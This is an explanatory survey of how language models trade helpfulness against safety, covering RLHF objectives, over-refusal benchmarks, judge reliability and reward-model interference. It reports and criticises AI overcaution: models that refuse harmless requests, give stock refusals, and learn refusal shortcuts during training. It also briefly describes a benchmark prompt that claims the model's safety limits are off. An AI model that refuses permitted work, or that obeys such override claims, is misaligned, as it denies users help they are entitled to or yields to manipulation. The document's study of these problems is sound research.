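# Balancing Helpfulness and Safety in Language Models: Retraining, Weight Averaging and Decoding-Time Alignment

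## Two goals, one model: the background

A large language model is a program that predicts text by computing a probability for every possible continuation of the words it is given. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people's requests. Developers want the assistant to be helpful, which means giving users what they asked for, and safe (many papers write "harmless"), which means avoiding content that would cause or assist harm. Training for either goal can make the model worse at the other. A model trained only to satisfy its users will also help those who want to hurt someone. If it is trained only to avoid harm, it can succeed by refusing every request. Methods for managing this trade-off retrain the model, average the weights of several trained models, or steer a model while it generates text.

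### What "helpful" and "safe" mean

Much of the vocabulary comes from Anthropic, where Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. By their definition, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content, declines to aid dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. They expected these criteria to conflict, and they noted that what counts as harm varies with the culture, user, time and place. Their definition of helpfulness already includes safety, because it tells the assistant to do the task "as long as this isn't harmful". To measure a trade-off between the two, researchers have to drop that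 exception and score how well a response serves the request, even when the request should be refused.

Helpfulness and safety do not conflict on most requests. For example, improving the flow of a user's essay helps the user and endangers nobody. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it intends its models to behave, that the vast majority of Claude's interactions involve no such conflict.

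*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with the question of how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks. Another follows the instruction more fully and is better structured. Someone judging only helpfulness should prefer the compliant response, while someone judging only harmlessness should prefer the refusal.

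Harder cases lie in between. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which accompanied the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, discusses a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, writing a school project or building explosives. This is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the user's purpose is unclear from the prompt. A model can err by refusing a harmless request (over-refusal) or by fulfilling a request it should have declined (harmful compliance). The 2026 constitution states that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", because a user who needed the answer goes without it.

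### From predicting text to scoring it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

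A freshly trained model continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. Developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect good answers from people or other models and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The result usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, which alignment starts from and stays close to.

Then come preference data. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another AI system picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y). The usual bridge between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a judge prefers one response to another at

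P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Judges prefer a response about 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher than the other response's, and about 88% of the time when it is two points higher. Only the difference matters, so rewards have no natural zero.

A cost model likewise scores responses for harm. Dai and colleagues had annotators mark a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, so that harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) identifies a weakness in this design. Annotators must rank one response as less harmless even when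 both are harmless, so one gets a higher cost for no good reason. If annotators tend to rank refusals as the most harmless responses, which seems likely, the cost model will favour a refusal over a useful answer that is also harmless.

### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, developers adjust the policy so that its responses score higher. When the judgments come from people, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

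maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

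Developers use this penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one, a sign that the policy was exploiting its quirks. The penalty also preserves variety in the responses. It is less clear how strong the penalty needs to be. The same team set its coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have left it out.

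The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. The reward dominates when β is small, and the policy stays close to the reference model when β is large. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, it stays at zero however high its reward, so this kind of training redistributes probability among responses the model could already have produced.

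For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the weights. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels and the model can learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Three answers about cleaning products

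To illustrate the formula, suppose a user asks which cleaning products must not be mixed, and the model has only three candidate answers. Answer A is a refusal. Answer B names the products and explains the danger. Answer C adds quantities and a procedure to what B says.

B is ordinary public safety information. New Jersey, for example, publishes a warning that bleach gives off toxic gas when mixed with ammonia or an acid, and lists the symptoms. C gives instructions for making the gas. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity a harmless answer has a cost score of zero.

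| Answer | Reference probability | Helpfulness | Cost | Probability after rewarding helpfulness alone (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B: names the products, explains the danger | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| C: adds quantities and procedure | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.78 |

The last column follows from the solution. The exponential factors are 1 for A, 2.72 for B and 7.39 for C. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.20, 0.82 and 3.69, which add up to 4.71. Dividing each product by 4.71 gives the new probabilities. Average helpfulness rises from 1.30 to 1.74, and expected cost from 1.00 to 1.57.

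Nobody rewarded harm here. C earned more points because it was more complete, and the training had no other information to go on.

The policy does not switch to C entirely because a mixture of answers scores higher. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 0.69, for a net score of 1.31, barely above the reference model's 1.30. The mixture in the table has a reward of 1.74 and a penalty of 0.19, for a net score of 1.55. Halving β to 0.5 raises the probability of C to 0.92, while raising β to 10 holds it at 0.53. Even with that heavy penalty, C, the recipe, remains the most common answer because it was already the most common in the reference model. A KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference model, including its faults, so it should not be mistaken for a safety measure.

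### The Pareto front

Each policy is a point on a plot of helpfulness against safety. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The Pareto front consists of the points for policies that no other policy dominates. At these points, neither goal can improve without some loss of the other.

In the cleaning example, always answering B (helpfulness 1, cost 0) dominates always answering A, the refusal (helpfulness 0, cost 0), because refusing lowers helpfulness without improving safety. Always answering C (helpfulness 2, cost 2) lies on the front, as does any random mixture of B and C. The reference model lies below the front. Answering B half the time and C half the time has the same expected cost of 1.00, but an average helpfulness of 1.50 instead of 1.30. The 0.20 difference equals the probability that the reference model refuses. A developer can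 therefore make this model safer in two ways. Replacing C with B moves along the front and reduces helpfulness. Replacing A with B moves toward the front and raises helpfulness without raising the expected cost, which leaves room to cut back on C as well.

Real models show both kinds of movement. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, began with a fine-tuned Llama 3 model that gave harmless responses 46.7% of the time, and set its helpfulness win rate at 50% as the baseline. DPO on safety data alone raised the harmless rate to 90.4% but lowered the win rate to 35.9%. DPO on helpfulness data alone raised the win rate to 68.3% but lowered the harmless rate to 30.0%. None of these three models beats another on both measures. But a model trained on both kinds of data together reached a harmless rate of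 99.5% and a win rate of 54.4%, better than both the starting model and the safety-only model on both measures. Its win rate was still well below the helpfulness-only model's 68.3%. Its training pairs were also selected from 16 sampled responses per prompt, so mixing the data may not explain all of the improvement.

To pick a point on the front, a developer needs a preference weighting, which sets how much each goal counts, for example 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) multiply each goal's reward by its weight, add the results, and trace a front by varying the weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

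### How the tension came to light

Bai and colleagues reported the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, when they trained an assistant at Anthropic on human preferences for both. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for help with writing, questions or plans and chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. The first batch of data contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

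Reward models trained on only one of these datasets did far worse than chance on the other, which means that the two kinds of judgment were often opposed, not just unrelated. This makes sense because when someone asks how to rob a bank, the more responsive answer is usually the more harmful one. But the harmlessness prompts came from people who were trying to cause trouble, so the result describes conflict on that sort of prompt and has little bearing on requests for help with essays and spreadsheets.

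Training on a mixture of the two datasets removed much of the problem, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They thought the larger models might be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

The two goals were harder to balance in the assistants themselves. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team thought this happened because "I can't answer that" already gets a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, whereas being helpful is difficult. The data added to the problem because red-teamers had picked the worse response each time, which left many examples of what to avoid but almost none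 of a good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains why the request is harmful. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed this. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants very helpful and much less harmful than assistants trained for helpfulness alone.

Some of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness turned out to be avoidable. Anthropic (2023) described constitutional AI, a later method that trains a model to follow a list of written principles. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models more helpful and more harmless than models from standard RLHF. The models were also less evasive and often explained their refusals.

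### Three places to intervene

Developers can manage the trade-off in three ways. They can change the training objective to include both goals, for instance by maximising helpfulness while capping expected harmfulness, as Dai and colleagues do. They can train one model per goal and average the models' weights, as in rewarded soups. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and intervene during generation, for instance with best-of-N, which samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score.

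The choice of method determines when the extra computation happens. Shi and colleagues point out that retraining on a weighted reward needs a new training run for every preference weighting. Weight averaging needs one trained model per goal and then allows any weighting. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) keep the model frozen because, they argue, retraining is expensive and a developer may have to repeat it for each application, user population or change in safety requirements. Steering a frozen model avoids those training runs but requires extra sampling or scoring for every answer.

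## How the trade-off is measured and how strong it is

Comparing these methods requires a measure of each goal. Most researchers get one by counting refusals. They give a model one set of harmless requests and one set of harmful requests, and record how often it makes each of two mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the two error rates as conditional probabilities:

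over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

The rates come from separate sets of prompts, so both can be low at once. A model that could always tell harmless requests from harmful ones would score zero on both. The trade-off arises because models sometimes confuse the two, so a more cautious model refuses more requests of both kinds.

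### The benchmarks

Harmless requests that a model might refuse are hard to find, because models answer almost all ordinary ones. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some use a figure of speech, and some have a fictional setting, such as a question about building a weapon in Minecraft. The team then made small edits to create 200 unsafe counterparts, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A model has to understand the request to do well on both sets, because the wording hardly differs.

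Some models of the time refused many safe prompts. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused, for example, to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. The team concluded that models were reacting to particular words rather than to what the user wanted.

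By 2024, XSTest had become too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its safe prompts properly. To produce harder prompts automatically, the team used Mixtral, a language model with few safety restrictions, to generate harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each into five harmless requests on a similar subject. They kept the prompts that a majority of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, and the team estimates that about 2% of them are still harmful. A subset of about 1,000, called Hard-1K, contains prompts that at least three leading models refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

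Refusal counts ignore the quality of the answers. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge each question and answer together. The annotators labelled each pair safe or unsafe and ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, as in the work of Dai and colleagues. A model can therefore answer a dangerous question and still count as harmless if the answer removes the risk.

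These graded judgments contain more information than refusal counts but are less reliable. Annotators agreed on the safe/unsafe label 82% of the time. They agreed on which of two answers was more helpful only 62% of the time, and on which was more harmless 61% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Such rankings are therefore noisy training data for reward and cost models.

### Why a single score misleads

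A model that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of zero, so it gets a perfect score on a test with only harmful prompts. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". A test with only harmless prompts has the opposite flaw, because a model that answers every request gets a perfect score. Averaging the two results does not solve the problem, because if the two sets are equally large, a model that always refuses, one that always answers and one that flips a coin all get about half of their decisions right.

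The effect shows up in real models too. In 2023, Mistral's 7B model refused almost none of the safe XSTest prompts but complied with even the most unsafe prompts. When Röttger and colleagues added a system prompt with safety instructions, unsafe answers became less common, but full refusals of safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 9.6%, an increase that a safety score alone would have missed.

Published safety scores can also combine measures that conflict. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) examined a leaderboard whose safety score averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model declines harmful requests, and two check whether its output contains harmful language. The paper compared the leaderboard with a ranking based on newly generated harmful prompts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. The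 seven refusal tests agreed fairly well with the new ranking (τ = 0.67), but the average of all nine was essentially unrelated to it (τ = −0.02). Anyone choosing a model by the combined score would have passed over some of the safest ones, such as the Qwen 3.5 models, which responded safely to 98–99% of the new prompts but scored only about 42% on one of the output tests.

### Four studies that seem to disagree

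If safer models achieve their safety by refusing more, harmful compliance and over-refusal should correlate negatively across models. Studies that instead report the share of harmful prompts handled safely should find a positive correlation with over-refusal. Pearson's r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ measures how closely two rankings match. Both range from −1 to 1.

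Cui and colleagues found a strong trade-off across 32 models. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless Hard-1K prompts (Spearman correlation 0.89). Claude models were the safest but refused harmless prompts most often, while Mistral models accepted most prompts of both kinds.

Deniz and colleagues reached a similar result with newer models and new prompts. They based the harmful prompts partly on a database of real AI incidents, and the harmless ones partly on Wikipedia articles about sensitive subjects. They tested 24 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.836 between safety and over-refusal, although the scores they list for all 24 models give about 0.77. At the extremes, Claude 3.5 responded safely to 99.3% of harmful prompts but refused 32% of harmless ones, while Gemini 3 answered every harmless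 prompt but responded safely to only 55.5% of harmful ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models on OR-Bench and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (Pearson r = −0.032). Some models showed the expected trade-off. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones, whereas a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 0.3% and gave unsafe answers to 29.7%. But Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures (0.8% and 0.2%), and Airavata, a 7B model from India, did badly on both (40.7% and 11.7%). The researchers concluded that the two errors are effectively independent.

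The fourth study explains some of the disagreement. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models plan the actions of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to generate 270 harmful instructions, such as one telling the robot to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each as a harmless instruction with a similar structure. On average, models violated medical ethics on 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. Across models, the Spearman correlation between the two rates was −0.099, not distinguishable from zero. Within the Claude family, however, it was −0.893, and within Gemini, −0.821.

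| Study | Models | Harmless prompts | Correlation of over-refusal with harmful compliance (negative = trade-off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 | Hard-1K, about 1,000 prompts that leading models refuse | −0.89 |
| Deniz and colleagues | 24 | 684 new prompts, with a preference for those that divide models | −0.84 |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72 | 270 rewritten robot instructions | −0.10 overall, −0.89 within Claude, −0.82 within Gemini |
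| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | OR-Bench | −0.03 (Pearson) |

### Better models and more cautious models

A trade-off can exist within each model and still disappear in a comparison between models, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the model refuses 16% of harmless requests and answers 16% of harmful ones. With the threshold at 0, it answers only 2% of harmful requests but refuses 50% of harmless ones. Now suppose a better model separates the two kinds of request more clearly, so that the curve for harmful requests is centred on 4. With a threshold of 2, it refuses only 2% of harmless requests and answers only 2% of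 harmful ones.

Changing the refusal threshold moves a model along a Pareto front, where answering fewer harmful requests means refusing more harmless ones, and vice versa. Distinguishing harmful from harmless requests more accurately lowers both error rates. Across models that differ in both threshold and accuracy, these two effects can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero between the error rates.

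The 21-model audit fits this account. Airavata is worse than Qwen 2.5 7B on both measures, so the two differ in quality, not caution. Airavata also strongly affects the result because its over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest. For the other 20 models, the rates that Al Hasan and Biswas list have a correlation of about −0.40, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.08). Spearman's ρ, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is about −0.31 for all 21 models. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate trade-off and only weakly support the claim that the errors are independent.

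The results within the Claude and Gemini families fit as well. Models from one developer probably share much of their training data and methods, so they should differ less in quality and more in caution. But each family had only seven models, and Nakao and Takemoto calculated these correlations after noticing the pattern in those two families. They report no such correlations for GPT, Llama, Qwen or Gemma. The results therefore suggest, but cannot show, that the pattern is general.

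SSP-Bench contains examples of both effects. Between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.5, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.2% to 3.2%, while unsafe responses to harmful prompts rose from 0.7% to 6.8%. That looks like a change in caution, though a very favourable one. GPT-4o did worse than Claude 4.5 on both measures, refusing 3.9% of harmless prompts and responding unsafely to 32% of harmful ones. Google's Gemma 3 models also seem to show a trade-off, since the 27B version refused fewer harmless prompts than the 1B version but was less safe. This example is less reliable because Deniz and colleagues give the 27B model a safety rate of 85.5% in their ranking but 13.5% in a comparison of judges.

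Making a model more cautious does not always make it much safer. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the 17 models with the highest violation rates, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The share of harmless instructions refused by MedGemma 4B, a medical model, rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, yet every model's violation rate on the harmful instructions stayed at or above 71.9%.

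### Differences in prompts and models

The models in OR-Bench and SSP-Bench also came from many developers, yet the trade-off was strong even across families, so differences in model quality cannot be the whole explanation.

The choice of harmless prompts probably accounts for part of the difference. Hard-1K consists of prompts that several leading models refused, and some of those models were among the 32 later tested. This partly builds the result into the benchmark, because cautious models' own refusals helped determine which prompts count against them. Deniz and colleagues avoided this by using a separate group of models to select prompts. However, for both the harmful and the harmless set, they favoured prompts on which about half of those models succeeded. Such prompts tend to lie near the boundary between what models answer and what they refuse, where a small change in caution affects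 both error rates. The narrow error margins in the 21-model audit imply that Al Hasan and Biswas used all 80,000 OR-Bench prompts, most of which are easier. Half of their models refused fewer than 3% of the prompts. Testing the same models on both the full set and Hard-1K would show how much the selection matters.

The sets of harmful prompts also differ. Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of the harmful prompts in the audit, where it also acted as judge, and to 48.3% of those in SSP-Bench. Many SSP-Bench prompts have a disguised purpose or include a claim of special authority. In one, the user tells the model that its safety limits are off and then asks how to manipulate a colleague. When nearly every model declines a set of blunt requests, safety scores vary little between models, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

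Even benchmarks that measure the same error can rank models differently. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest. Deniz and colleagues found that their over-refusal ranking agreed fairly well with one based on OR-Bench (τ = 0.60) but not with one based on XSTest (τ = −0.16). A model that handles ambiguous words well may still refuse a sincere question about a sensitive subject.

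The studies also differ in their tasks and models. In the robot study, models had to plan actions, and the rewriting replaced the harmful verb in each instruction with an appropriate one. That may have made the harmless instructions easier to recognise than a borderline question in a chat. The 72 models had between 0.6 billion and 685 billion parameters and dated from early 2024 to April 2026. Among the open-weight models, the newer and larger ones were safer. A trade-off would be harder to detect across such a wide range of ability than among recent models from major developers.

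These differences make it hard to give one figure for the strength of the trade-off. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no shared protocol for testing several aspects of safety across leading models. Developers use different judges, assumptions about attackers and numbers of attempts. The most plausible reading of the four studies is that the trade-off is strong on borderline requests and between versions of otherwise similar models, but much weaker across models of very different quality, where some are better at both.

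### Judges that blur the two goals

Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, and judges are better at recognising refusals than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The two judges' measurements of over-refusal were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990), but their measurements of harmful compliance were much less correlated (r = 0.356). On a set of hateful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that came with disclaimers or gave indirect help. Random errors of this kind weaken any correlation, so they may have contributed to the near-zero result.

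The judges in SSP-Bench ranked the models by safety in almost the same order (ρ = 0.968), but on average the stricter judge rated 75% of responses to harmful prompts as safe, while the more lenient one rated 96% as safe. Rankings from such a benchmark are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

A judge can also hide the trade-off by giving similar scores for both goals. When Chittepu and colleagues compared methods for steering a frozen model, they had GPT-4o-mini rate responses for helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Across all methods and settings, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73. Scores from separate reward and cost models had a correlation of only 0.13. Changing the weight on safety clearly affected the scores from the separate models but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings for best-of-N. The team thinks that GPT-4o-mini based both ratings on overall quality.

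Another possible explanation is that the judge scores helpfulness as being helpful as long as nobody gets hurt, which is how Askell and colleagues defined it. A harmful answer would then deserve a low score on both scales. That definition is reasonable, but scores based on it cannot measure the trade-off. A low correlation would not prove that the scores are accurate, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The separate models are better for measuring the trade-off because their training separates the two goals, but their scores still need checking against human judgments.

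### Refusals that depend on the wording

An error rate also doesn't measure whether a model refuses consistently. A model may refuse one version of a harmless question and answer another that means the same thing. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied this with about 10,000 prompts. They generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal benchmarks and kept those that passed checks for similar meaning, different wording and low risk.

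For each prompt that a model refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that it had answered. They calculated a confusion score from differences in the representations of the words, the probabilities the model assigned to them and how predictable each prompt as a whole was to the model. A score of 0.75 or more counted as a severe inconsistency. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

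The cutoff exaggerates that contrast. The average confusion scores differed only modestly, at 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, but Mistral's average was just below the cutoff. The score also rises when the model processes two prompts more differently, which could mean that the prompts differ in some relevant way. A direct count of how often the decision changes within a group of paraphrases would be easier to interpret.

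Still, the method shows how consistently a model refuses when a question is reworded, which refusal rates do not. Mistral 7B refused risky-sounding paraphrases more often than low-risk ones (9.8% against 4.2% in two of the groups). But only 28% of its refusals in the risky group were severely inconsistent, compared with 59% in the low-risk group, whose wording stayed close to the original prompts. Users who get a refusal to an innocent question may therefore get an answer by rephrasing it, and a benchmark with only one wording of each question cannot separate these refusals from ones that persist across rewordings.

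## Why training for one goal can harm the other

If a model refuses a question but answers the same question when the user rewords it, the danger of the request cannot explain the refusal. Part of the trade-off therefore seems to come from training, and researchers have proposed three ways this could happen. Helpfulness and harmlessness may compete for the same parts of a reward model. Many training prompts may let a model meet only one of the two goals. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also change how it answers harmless ones.

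### Competition inside the reward model

A policy learns from its reward model's scores, so the conflict may begin in the reward model. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on comparisons Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. A third learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, a third only from the harmlessness comparisons, and a third from both. All were small versions of the language models GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

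The table shows how often each group gave the better of two responses the higher score. Guessing would get 50%.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Easy) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Adversarial instructions (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| Dangerous requests, refusal is better | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts, refusal is better | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
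| Safe XSTest prompts, answer is better | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The mixed models matched the helpfulness specialists on ordinary instructions but did much worse than the harmlessness specialists on dangerous requests. They were also less accurate on held-out comparisons from their own training data. The mixed version of the smallest SmolLM2 model reached 64.4% accuracy, while the two specialists reached 70.3% and 70.6%.

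Comparing each of the mixed models' scores with the best specialist's makes the mixed models look worse than they are. The harmlessness specialists preferred a refusal for 94% of the safe XSTest prompts, so a policy trained on their scores would probably refuse almost anything that sounds dangerous. Only the mixed models had learned to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. They were right 75% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of XSTest prompt, while both kinds of specialist were right only slightly more than half the time.

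The same problem affects a measure that Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioural retention, which is the share of cases that at least one specialist got right and the mixed model also got right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. But when the specialists choose opposite responses, one of them is always right, so the mixed model would have to be right every time to retain everything.

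Unexpectedly, harmlessness training improved accuracy on adversarial instructions, and helpfulness training pushed it well below chance. In these tests, the worse response looks helpful but does not do what the user asked. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive responses. However, the harmlessness specialists also chose the worse response to ordinary instructions more than 80% of the time. A model that simply gave low scores to eager, detailed answers would show the same pattern, because such answers are usually better on ordinary tests and worse on adversarial ones. The mixed models did not keep the advantage on adversarial instructions.

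The researchers identified the neurons (small computing units in the network) that were most active on helpfulness data and on harmlessness data. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to either goal lowered accuracy by about one point at most. Part of this difference may be due to the size of the shared group, which should be about twice as large as either of the others given the 50% overlap.

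Tanwar and Atanasova also conclude that each goal's neurons suppress the other goal, but the simpler explanation for their results is that switching off neurons made the models guess more. When they switched off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness specialists, accuracy on safe XSTest prompts rose from 6% to about 33%. But accuracy on unsafe prompts fell from 99% to 71%, and scores on nearly all the other two-choice tests also moved towards 50%, the score expected from guessing.

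A further experiment gives better evidence of conflict. The researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two copies changed its accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests it was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. The shared neurons therefore seem to carry conflicting information about when to refuse, but they show little sign of conflict on helpfulness tests.

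Interference may also matter less in larger models. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed models trailed the specialists by about 6 points at 135 million parameters and by about 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend. Bai and colleagues also found that larger reward models handled the mixture better, so these results may not apply to the much larger models that companies use today.

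### Prompts that allow only one goal to be met

Huang and colleagues trace the conflict to the training prompts. They collected one set of prompts about harmful subjects and another of ordinary requests, and had a model answer each prompt 16, 32 or 64 times. A language model rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled the response safe or unsafe. If good compromises between helpfulness and safety existed but were rare, more sampling should have found them.

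Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 hardly changed the distribution of helpfulness scores on the safety prompts, where more than 30% of responses got the lowest score. It also didn't improve the model trained on the selected responses to both kinds of prompt. That model's win rate was 54.4% with 16 samples, 53.0% with 32 and 54.3% with 64, and its harmless rate stayed above 99%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompt limits how well a response can do on both goals.

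For openly harmful prompts, this is close to true by definition. The researchers told the judge to ignore safety and give a 1 to any response with no useful information, so a plain refusal to explain how to build a bomb gets a 1 on every attempt. The low scores show that the two goals conflict on such prompts, which was already clear, and most developers would be content with a 1.

Safety training also made the model less helpful on other prompts, which is harder to explain. Safety training alone lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, which consists mostly of ordinary instructions, by 14 points. A conflict within the training prompts cannot fully explain this drop, because those prompts are not in the test. The model must have applied something it learned from them to other prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut. If a stock refusal is always a good response to safety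 prompts, the model can do well on them without learning which requests it should refuse.

Their remedy, called MORA, rewrites the prompts so that the shortcut no longer works:

1. Find safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness score is below 3.5.
2. Pair each with an unrelated harmless request, and have a language model write four messages that contain both.
3. Have the model being trained answer each message eight times, and discard messages whose answers are all safe or all unsafe.
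4. Score the remaining answers with a reward model, and keep the message with the largest gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one.
5. Use those two answers as a preference pair for DPO.

In one example, a user wants to have a neighbour's legally parked car towed and also asks about a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy. The best response declines to help with the car and explains the technique. Refusing the whole message is safe but unhelpful, so the model has to learn which part to refuse.

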